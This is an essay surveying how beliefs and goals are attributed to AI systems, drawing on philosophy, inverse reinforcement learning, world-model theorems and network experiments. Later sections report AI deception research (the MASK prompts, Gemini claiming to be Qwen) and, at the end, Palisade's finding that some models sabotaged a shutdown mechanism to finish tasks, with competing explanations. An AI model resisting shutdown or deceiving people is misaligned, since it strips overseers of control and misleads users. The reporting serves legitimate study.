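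By the predictive test, the machine knows that Paris is the capital of France, because assuming so predicts thousands of its answers and takes far less space than listing them. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. A representational theorist would also deny that it knows the fact, because no single structure in the machine stands for it. If an engineer edits one entry so that the machine answers "Rome", its other answers about Paris stay the same, whereas they would change together in a system that consulted one stored fact.

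Newell's account supports conflicting answers about whether the machine knows the capital. By his functional definition of knowledge, it does. But his remark about programmers implies that there should be a structure that holds the fact, and here one could point only to a huge number of separate entries. After an hour, the list runs out, and no further processing would produce a reply. By Newell's test for missing knowledge, the machine then doesn't know how to go on. An observer who knew about the list would predict this, unlike one who had credited the machine with ordinary knowledge of the world.

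No real network could be a table like this. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, a table of hundred-word conversations would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

A real network must therefore generate its answers, as Newell's chess player does, but it need not have a separate structure for each belief or habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens an attack by another, and its opponents can learn to expect them. Yet it may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because each one can emerge from the search independently. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models use this exact mechanism, but the example shows that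 a behavior can be regular enough to predict without having a common internal cause.

### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers argues that to explain a network in the way people explain one another, researchers would have to find what philosophers call its propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire, intention, supposition and degree of belief. He calls this search propositional interpretability. Researchers would need to identify whole propositions, which can be true or false, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They would also need to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal.

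Some attitudes are occurrent, meaning active at the moment, and others are dispositional, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers places a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. A researcher who studies only the activations for one prompt will miss any belief the prompt doesn't activate.

Belief and desire are everyday categories, and Chalmers expects researchers to refine them. He also proposes "generalised" propositional attitudes, which include states that aren't structured like sentences, such as a mouse's internal map of its surroundings. A system can have these attitudes without having a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

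Philosophers in the 1970s worked on a similar task, called radical interpretation. The interpreter has to work out what someone believes, wants and means, without knowing any of the three at the start. In 1973, Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. David Lewis replied in 1974 with an interpreter who knows every relevant physical fact about a man called Karl. Nobody could collect that much information about a human being, but researchers can come close for a network. Chalmers therefore thinks interpreting a network from its internal states and relevant facts about its environment is much closer to a practical task than interpreting Karl.

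Chalmers's goal for the field is thought logging. A thought logger would take these facts as input and print the network's attitudes as they change. For a chess player, the log might show the goal of winning, an 80% degree of belief that moving the queen to f8 will win, the new goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log could be infinite, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. He suggests logging only active judgements, the most significant attitudes, or attitudes that match a query. A better logger would also give the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

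He assesses four current methods against this goal. Causal tracing finds the activations that matter most for a given answer, so it deals with whole propositions. Researchers used it to find where a language model represents the location of the Eiffel Tower. After they edited the model to put the tower in Rome, it generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the edit had not changed a robust belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time.

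Probes can detect a proposition in a network's activations. Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, using cases where they already know whether the proposition is true. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to re-express activations as a small number of active features from a very large set. They could support an open-ended log, because researchers don't choose the features in advance. However, most of the interpretable features seem to be concepts at most. One feature is active when a model flatters its user, but a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. Chalmers suggests combining this method with one that detects which concepts a network has bound together, for example whether it has bound living in Italy to Greg or to someone else.

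The fourth method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This reasoning already consists of propositions and can include goals and probabilities, but it often omits or inaccurately describes the processing that produced the answer.

Some critics object to Chalmers's whole project because they think AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. In reply, he claims only that the systems have generalised attitudes. Others object that an algorithmic account could already predict everything. He agrees that it will often predict better, but argues that people would find it hard to follow and that it would not give the system's reasons or capture generalisations that hold across different mechanisms.

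Another worry is that AI psychology may be very unlike human psychology. Chalmers replies that any system with beliefs and desires should at least roughly do what it believes will get it what it desires, since acting this way is plausibly part of having beliefs and desires. This is close to Newell's principle of rationality, but Newell presented it as a law of behaviour. If it is partly a definition, then a system that violates it badly enough has no beliefs or desires, so it does not refute the law.

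A network's internal states may also not determine what its beliefs are about. Hilary Putnam argued that "water" would refer to a different substance when used by someone on a planet whose seas contained a lookalike liquid. Chalmers would give the thought logger facts about the environment where they are available, and otherwise accept a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

Language models also contradict themselves. Chalmers takes consistent answers to suggest that a model has a belief, which may be false. If the answer changes with the wording of the prompt, he thinks the model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief.

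The largest gap in his programme is the lack of a theory for inferring a network's attitudes from its states. He acknowledges that nobody has anything close to a complete theory, and he hopes that work on AI will help to develop one. Until then, two thought loggers built on different theories could produce different logs for the same network.

### Four standards for belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose something more modest in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They give four criteria for treating an internal representation as belief-like:

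- Accuracy: what the representation marks as true should mostly be true, at least on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together. A model that represents a statement as very probable should represent its negation as improbable.
- Uniformity: the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects. A pattern of activations that marks true statements about cities should also mark true statements about medicine.
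- Use: the model should draw on the representation when it produces its output, so that altering the representation alters what the model does.

Each criterion is weak by itself. A consistent work of fiction is coherent without being true, and an accurate representation that the model never uses would not explain its behaviour. Together, the criteria come close to what Newell said programmers mean by knowledge, and they add ways to test for it. Block's machine could not meet them by giving good answers, because they apply to a system's internals. The criteria cover only belief, so identifying a network's goals would require other standards.

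### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind side with Dennett. They say that a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. An explicit internal representation is perhaps sufficient for belief, but it isn't necessary. They need an account like this because they want to test deception detectors, and an AI system deceives strategically only if it is trying to make someone believe something false.

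An observer can often guess an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. The observer can usually assume that an animal wants things such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody knows which desires to assume for a language model, so the observer has to infer its beliefs and desires at once. In ordinary conversation, a model's only actions are its statements, so if it contradicts itself, the observer has no other kind of action to use in working out which statement it believes.

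The prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Before a conversation, Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini said that it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed Gemini's belief, whereas an experimenter who assumed that Gemini always knows its own identity would call this a lie. They considered whether Gemini was only obeying instructions, but telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

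They got a different result with prompts from MASK, a test of honesty in language models. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the experimenters told the model after MASK prompts that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

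The model drops some claims easily and holds on to others, and the predictive test can detect this difference. It is less clear that the difference is between pretence and belief, since an actor determined to stay in character is as hard to shake as a sincere believer. The result with "pretend" is evidence against the view that the model is acting, but the two prompts also differ in what they ask for. Smith and colleagues call for more careful study of how contexts change a model's beliefs.

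### The network or the character

If Gemini is playing a secret service agent, it is unclear whose beliefs an observer should describe. *Role play with large language models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) treats a chatbot as playing a character, which lets people use words such as "believes" for the character without assuming that the network resembles a human being. The network may not even have settled on one character. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot may claim to be thinking of an object when the network has not selected one. The chatbot only has to keep its answers consistent, and it may reveal a different object if the user regenerates the last reply.

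*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, proposes a related idea, that training on text teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users normally interact with. The paper leaves open how much of the network's behaviour this character explains.

An observer who treats the character as the agent can often give a simple knowledge-level explanation. For example, when a network plays a secret service officer, the officer says that everything is secure because he wants to hide a breach and knows that power cuts could explain the gaps in the records. This explanation predicts his next line well, but it applies only to that conversation, and we can't use it to work out what else the network can do. A network playing a medieval doctor may recommend bloodletting for a fever, then explain in its next conversation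 why bloodletting doesn't help.

An observer who treats the network as the agent might say that it knows how a man who wants to mislead a president would talk, and that its goal is to produce the kind of text that its training rewarded. They would not say that the network itself wants to mislead the president. This explanation applies to every conversation, but the observer can predict very little from it until they work out what the character would say. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about the goal of reducing training error. One could say that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, but animals don't think about fitness, and observers predict their behaviour better by assuming that they want food.

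The default assistant is a middle case. If training has made its beliefs and goals stable, ascribing them to it predicts its behaviour across many conversations, whereas ascribing beliefs to a one-off character does not. Gemini's return to its usual identity after the MASK prompts is consistent with such stability. The Qwen experiment shows a limit to it, because a single line of instructions changed what the assistant said about itself.

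## What mathematical results say about inferring knowledge from behaviour

An observer who describes a system by its beliefs and goals usually has to infer both from its behaviour. Whether behaviour is enough to infer them is partly a mathematical question. Even a system's complete behaviour is compatible with any goals if the observer assumes nothing about how rational the system is. But if the observer knows the goals and the system is good at reaching them, its behaviour can reveal much of what it knows about its environment.

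### Three workers who choose the same drinks

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. The planner accounts for all of the agent's rationality, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. An observer who knows the whole policy and how the environment works tries to recover the planner and the reward function.

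Suppose an office machine always gives out free coffee. Its tea is free on some days and costs money on others. A worker takes tea when it is free and coffee when it isn't. At least three accounts fit this behaviour:

| Account | Rewards when tea is free | Rewards when tea costs money | How the worker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, reward *R* | tea 1, coffee 0.5 | tea 0.2, coffee 0.5 | highest reward |
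| Anti-rational, reward −*R* | tea −1, coffee −0.5 | tea −0.2, coffee −0.5 | lowest reward |
| Habit, no preferences | tea 0, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee 0 | tea if free, otherwise coffee |

The rational worker likes tea, but not enough to pay for it. The anti-rational worker has the opposite tastes and always picks the drink they want less. The worker with a habit doesn't care which drink they get. A colleague fetching drinks on a day when tea is free should bring tea to the rational worker, coffee to the anti-rational worker, and either drink to the worker with a habit.

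Watching for longer would not help tell these accounts apart. The rational and anti-rational accounts predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, because reversing the rewards and reversing the way of choosing cancel each other out. The habit account can match any behaviour, since a habit can include a separate rule for each situation. In general, for any reward function *R* and any policy π, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. One such planner ignores the rewards and always outputs π.

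This limits the reply Newell could make to Clancey, that we can use predictions to choose between rival descriptions. The observer could use Garfield's next meal to tell hunger from fear of an explosion only by assuming that Garfield acts sensibly on what he wants and believes.

The ambiguity matters for a machine that tries to help someone by working out their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the machine's shortfall is at least half the worst shortfall any policy could have.

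### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. A program that can write out a planner and a reward function needs only one more step, applying the planner to the rewards, to produce the policy. From the policy, a few more instructions produce the habit account. The habit account is therefore never much more complex than any other account that fits:

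*K*(habit account) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

Here (*p*, *R*) is any planner and reward function that produce the policy, and *c* is a small constant.

The same argument applies to an account in which the agent is rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else. This account resembles Newell's complete table of preferences, which only restates what the agent will do. Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact reverse, because a sensible account and its anti-rational opposite differ by little more than two minus signs.

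These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a buyer would have to include the size of every such effect, and the policy alone doesn't determine which effects count as mistakes. The support for the conjecture is informal, and includes evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and that people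 sometimes change their minds about what is rational when they hear an argument. The conjecture may not hold for a network that pursues one simple goal efficiently. Even then, the sensible account could be at best slightly simpler than the habit account.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied in 2000, infers reward functions from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with rewards and finds a policy that earns them. The inverse method turns Newell's principle of rationality into a calculation, in which the observer looks for rewards that would make the observed actions rational.

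Even if the agent is perfectly rational, its behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the agent's order of preference stays the same. More seriously, many different reward functions can make the same policy optimal in a single environment. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an observer can resolve this second ambiguity by watching the agent act optimally in a sufficiently varied set of environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even then, because it comes from not knowing whether the agent acts optimally.

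Many methods assume that the agent is noisily rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If a worker takes tea on 73% of days and coffee on 27%, the observer infers that tea is worth 1 more than coffee, because 73 is about 2.7 times 27 and e¹ is about 2.7. This assumption gives a definite answer but fails when mistakes are systematic. If the machine has confusing labels and the worker gets tea by mistake on most days, the observer still infers a preference for tea. Owain Evans and colleagues instead inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but they had to decide in advance which biases to consider.

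Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a good reason or a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The principle of rationality is one of them. It rules out the worker who always picks the worse drink, but it is not enough to separate goals from mistakes in an agent that is only partly rational.

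Looking inside a network might show researchers whether it compares options or follows a fixed rule, which would separate the rational worker from the one with a habit. The rational and anti-rational accounts are harder to separate, because picking the highest score and picking the lowest cost can be the same arithmetic with the signs changed. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost, and people don't generally consider those programs irrational.

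### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

An agent's knowledge is easier to infer when its goals are known. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows only that some optimal controller is a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be as trivial as doing the same thing in every state. The theorem therefore does not establish the claim it is known for, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

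Their own theorem is about causal models. A causal model consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. They make four main assumptions:

- The observer knows which variables make up the environment and knows the agent's utility function, which scores each outcome.
- The agent's decision affects its score but not the environmental variables that the score depends on. Diagnosing a patient fits this description, but driving a car does not.
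- No single policy is best for every way the environment could be.
- The agent knows what has changed and copes with it. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, altering its values by a rule that ignores the other variables, and choosing at random between such changes. After any of them, the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible. This shortfall is its regret.

Under these assumptions, for almost every environment, the observer can use the agent's decisions to work out an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. Each estimated probability *P*′ satisfies

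|*P*′(value | causes) − *P*(value | causes)| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. A perfect agent therefore reveals the exact model. With an imperfect agent, the observer may miss weak causal links but will not add false ones. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, for example one in which a variable changes how widely the score varies but never its average.

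The proof works by finding the point where the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Suppose a doctor has to decide, without examining patients, whether to treat them. She scores 1 for treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. The observer wants to find *p*, the probability of illness in a fully vaccinated population. The doctor knows that each patient comes from this population with probability *q*, and otherwise from a group in which everyone is ill. On average, treating scores *qp* + (1 − *q*) and not treating scores *q*(1 − *p*). These are equal when *q* = 1/(2(1 − *p*)).

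If the doctor stops treating once *q* passes 0.625, the observer can solve for *p* and get 0.2. If the doctor switches at about 0.83 in an unvaccinated population, the probability of illness there is 0.4, so vaccination halves it. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, which puts *p* between about 0.16 and 0.24. After estimating the probabilities for the variables that affect the score directly, the observer moves to their causes and continues backwards along the arrows.

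Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret after such changes. In their setting, coping with the changes is therefore equivalent to having the information in a causal model.

### Agents that reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a probability *P* that doesn't change over time, and the agent can reach every state from every other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

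A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher at the next step. It can also offer a choice of sequences, any of which will do. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent chooses its actions from the goal and what has happened so far, without randomness. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. By the theorem, the agent's policy then determines an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability, with an error of at most

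|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound falls as the agent handles longer goals or becomes more reliable. For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent has a bound below 0.05 at depth 2,001. For long goals and small δ, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

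The proof again finds a switching point. For example, a robot might open a sticky door on 30% of its pushes. The observer gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then open the door at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then open it more than *k* times. If *k* is 2, the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice, so a perfect agent presses blue. If *k* is 3, the door has a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so the agent presses red. The agent therefore switches at 3, the median number of successes in ten pushes. Because the button press comes first and commits the robot to one option, the observer can find this median without seeing the door move. With 100 pushes, which make a goal of depth 201, a perfect agent switches at 30, and an agent with δ = 0.3 can switch only at 29, 30 or 31.

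A simplified version of the procedure was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell from 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps, using goals with a depth setting of 10, to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps, with a setting of 600. The extraction worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The experiment supports the extraction procedure, but because these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned, it doesn't add evidence that networks without a built-in model acquire one.

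Two papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the estimate is then less accurate, and to agents that see only part of the environment's state. It also shows that the result holds for less general agents, and gives a case in which an optimal agent need not know the transition probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives similar results for agents with low regret on average, by reducing prediction to a series of two-way bets.

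### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Suppose a robot can press either of two buttons to open a hatch immediately. Always pressing the left one is optimal whether both buttons work 10% of the time or both work 90% of the time. The observer sees the same policy in both cases, so can't narrow down either probability.

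An optimal agent presses the button that works better, so an observer learns something about which one that is. But the agent only needs to know which button is better, so the observer can't use its choices to put any limit on how likely either button is to work.

The doctor's decisions also have immediate results, but the observer can mix an unknown probability with a known one until the doctor changes her decision. With the sticky door, the observer varies the number of successes. Goals about a single next step give the observer no such quantity to vary.

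### What each theorem takes as given

The negative and positive results concern different parts of a knowledge-level description, the agent's goals and its knowledge of the environment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who knows the environment and the policy can't recover the goals without assuming something about the agent's rationality. The theorems about world models show that an observer who knows the policy and the goals, and assumes that the agent is competent, can recover its knowledge of the environment. Richens and colleagues describe their procedure as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

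Competence is easier to check than rationality because an observer who knows the goal can count successes. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a δ of at most 0.2 for that goal, whatever the best possible rate is. An observer who doesn't know the goal can't count successes, so the worker who always gets the drink they like least looks just as successful as the one who gets their favourite.

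The goals in the 2025 theorem are also instructions, which an agent can follow without wanting to. If an agent reliably does what people ask, its policy contains information about the environment, whether it obeys out of loyalty, habit or a plan of its own. The theorem can therefore support a claim about what an agent knows without showing what it wants.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one. Suppose an agent sees rain and umbrellas appear together. To reach new goals in an unchanged street, it may need only the probabilities of what comes next, and these usually don't reveal which causes the other. To adapt when someone starts handing out free umbrellas, the agent must know that umbrellas don't cause rain.

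None of these results covers an observer who knows neither the agent's beliefs nor its goals, which is often the case with language models. Leonard Savage proved that an agent with a complete and consistent set of preferences acts as if it had particular beliefs and utilities, so in principle an observer can recover both together. But the theorem requires a strong form of rationality, and the beliefs it assigns need not reflect anything the agent has learned. Richens and colleagues note that it might be possible to fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random.

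They also offer a version of their own theorem for false beliefs, which replaces success in the real environment with success according to the agent's own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. This is closer to what Newell's observer wants, but it assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it.

### How the agent holds the knowledge

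The theorems show that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment but, as Richens and colleagues note, not that the agent uses such a model to choose its actions. A network computes its policy from its weights and activations, so the information must be in them. But it could be spread across the whole network in a form that nobody can read without testing the agent on many goals.

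The theorems would hold even for a giant lookup table like Ned Block's conversation machine. If the table listed a good action for every goal and history, the observer could use the listed actions to infer the probability that the door opens, although no single entry would represent that probability.

The recovered knowledge can also have gaps. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, testing even a perfect agent with 100 attempts gives an estimate of zero, and an agent can satisfy the theorem without having learned about such rare events. An agent may also know more than its policy shows. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, it fails the competence condition, and Richens and colleagues accept that probing its activations might then find knowledge that their procedure misses.

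## Experiments and incident reports that explain behaviour by beliefs and goals

The theorems about world models assume an observer who can consult an agent's whole policy. An experimenter sees only a sample of answers, so has to choose situations in which rival explanations predict different behaviour. Researchers have done this for neural networks, without looking at weights or activations, to find out what a network knows about its subject and which goal explains something it did.

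### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and the compass direction of every move between them. The experimenters took the routes from a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but never showed the networks the map. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. On new pairs of start and destination, at least 96% of each network's routes were drivable, and 97% of those from the shortest-route network were the shortest available.

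An observer could explain this by saying that the networks know the street map. They also chose a legal next move almost 100% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because in some tasks a program can get a similar score without keeping track of the state. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks one at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

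Their own tests cover moves further ahead. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same moves are possible from then on, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. The shortest-route network did this in 10% of cases and the random-route network in 50%. If two routes reach different intersections, some continuations are legal after one and illegal after the other. The random-route network recognised nearly all of these and the shortest-route network only 20%. The 20% figure is a slightly unfair measure of the shortest-route network's map, since the network may reject a legal continuation simply because no shortest route would include it.

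A test with detours avoids that problem. The experimenters let a network choose its moves but sometimes substituted a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's routes were valid. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, 69% were valid, and with a 10% chance, only 8% were. Someone who knew the map would find another way round, so these results count against the explanation that the network knows the map. They are still consistent with a weaker explanation, that it knows which moves tend to follow one another on shortest routes. In this respect the network resembles the table program, which can't carry.

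The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the experimenters replaced half of its moves, so assuming that it knows the map predicts its routes well. But when they drew the map that its routes implied, some streets ran in impossible directions and others passed over other streets. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

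The tests are hard but not impossible. Vafa and colleagues also tried them on two networks that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello. The network trained on artificially generated games did well and coped with detours, while the one trained on championship games failed at once.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler accurately described the shapes of planetary orbits in the 17th century. Newton later explained them by a force, which he could also use to work out things that Kepler's ellipses do not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has taken the same step.

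They trained a network with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. To find out what lay behind these predictions, they used a procedure they call an inductive bias probe:

1. Choose the facts that should matter if the network has learned a given theory. For Newton's mechanics, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
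2. Make up a task whose answers depend only on those facts, and retrain a copy of the network on 100 examples of it.
3. Record the copy's answers for other orbits. Many rules fit so few examples, so the answers show which rules the network favours. This is the kind of bias that an observer had to know to predict ID3.
4. Do this for 100 such tasks, and check whether orbits that are similar in the chosen facts receive similar answers. For comparison, do the same with a program that gets the facts directly.

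The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. By this measure, its generalisations were not based on Newtonian mechanics.

Vafa and colleagues then retrained it to predict a quantity that Newton's law determines, the force between a planet and its sun:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The retraining data included two forces from every test orbit. Since the masses stay the same along an orbit, this left only the effect of distance to work out. The experimenters then ran a program that searches for a short formula matching the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search found Newton's law on all five samples when applied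 to the predictions of a simple program that received the true state and answered from the two most similar cases it had seen.

That control shows that the examples were enough for anything that already described orbits in the right terms. Vafa and colleagues say the network extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. The formulas may also mean only that no short law fits the network's predictions. A separate network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses failed in the same way, so the failure was not just due to planets being too light to move their suns.

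The result is evidence against Newton's mechanics as a description of what the network knows, but it doesn't identify a better one, because the probe can only test a theory that someone proposes. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues found a better candidate. When they retrained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Their networks also tended to confuse different boards that allow the same moves. Knowing the legal moves is enough for the networks' original task, and assuming they know only that predicts their errors better than assuming they know the whole board.

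*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the orbit result as gravitational forces failing to emerge in the network's internal representations, and treats the reason as an open question. That description goes further than the experiment, which tested the answers of retrained copies. A network could compute something like a force internally even if its briefly retrained copies didn't use it.

Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that those numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. Such models have been trained on a great deal of physics text and can state Newton's law when asked, so the failure looks like one of access in Newell's sense. But the test covered only five solar systems and involved no retraining,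 so it is weak evidence.

### Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

The experimenters in these studies knew what each network was supposed to do. To explain behaviour by a goal, an observer also needs a measure of how strongly the system pursues it. Success at a task is a poor measure, because a system can fail through inability as well as lack of effort.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues try to separate a model's capabilities from its goal-directedness, which they define as its willingness to use those capabilities for the goal it has been given. Suppose a model can look up prices and add them, but when asked to find the cheapest of twenty shopping baskets, it looks up half of the prices and guesses the rest. It should then score low on goal-directedness, because it had the capabilities to do better. On four main tasks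 that required models to combine several capabilities, most models were not fully goal-directed.

This comes close to measuring how well the principle of rationality holds for a particular model and goal. However, a low score could mean either that the model lacks any strong goal or that it has a different one, such as finishing quickly.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a formal measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It computes how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The observer treats the system as noisily rational, and sets the amount of noise to whatever predicts best. Suppose a worker chooses between two drinks every day, and the goal in question is to have as much money left as possible. If the worker takes the cheaper drink on 90% of days, the best such prediction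 gives it a probability of 0.9. Measured in bits, the gain over a coin toss is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53

A worker who always took the cheaper drink would score 1, and one who took it half the time would score 0.

The paper proves that rescaling the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and that a system scores zero for any goal about something it can't influence. The measure also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's account in which an agent gets a reward for whatever it does, because an observer can restrict the goals to outcomes, such as money left, rather than the actions themselves. So far the measure has been tested only in small experiments in simple simulated environments.

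A high score still does not identify a single goal. If a worker always avoids tea and tea is always the more expensive drink, someone has to change the prices to find out whether the worker is saving money or dislikes tea.

### Two explanations for resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models a simple task and warned them that their machine might shut down before they had finished. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models.

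One explanation is self-preservation, meaning that the model has its own goal of continuing to run and ignores instructions that conflict with it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed a more mundane explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). In their account, the model was told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and wrongly concluded that finishing the task took priority. Both explanations fit the original observation.

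Researchers first read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during Palisade's shutdown test, and found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. They then changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the model stopped resisting. If a strong drive for self-preservation had caused the resistance, it should have continued after that change.

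One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposed a third explanation. The model may recognise that staying on is useful for many goals, but not give this enough weight to override an explicit order. Another commenter saw little evidence of such a general tendency, and distinguished it from the narrower reasoning that a model has to keep running to finish its current task. The following table gives the behaviour each explanation predicts.

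| Explanation | Task, priority unclear | Task, shutdown explicitly first | No task, no instructions about shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong goal of staying on | resists | resists | resists |
| Goal of finishing the task, confusion over priority | resists | complies | complies |
| Goal of staying on, weaker than explicit orders | resists | complies | resists |

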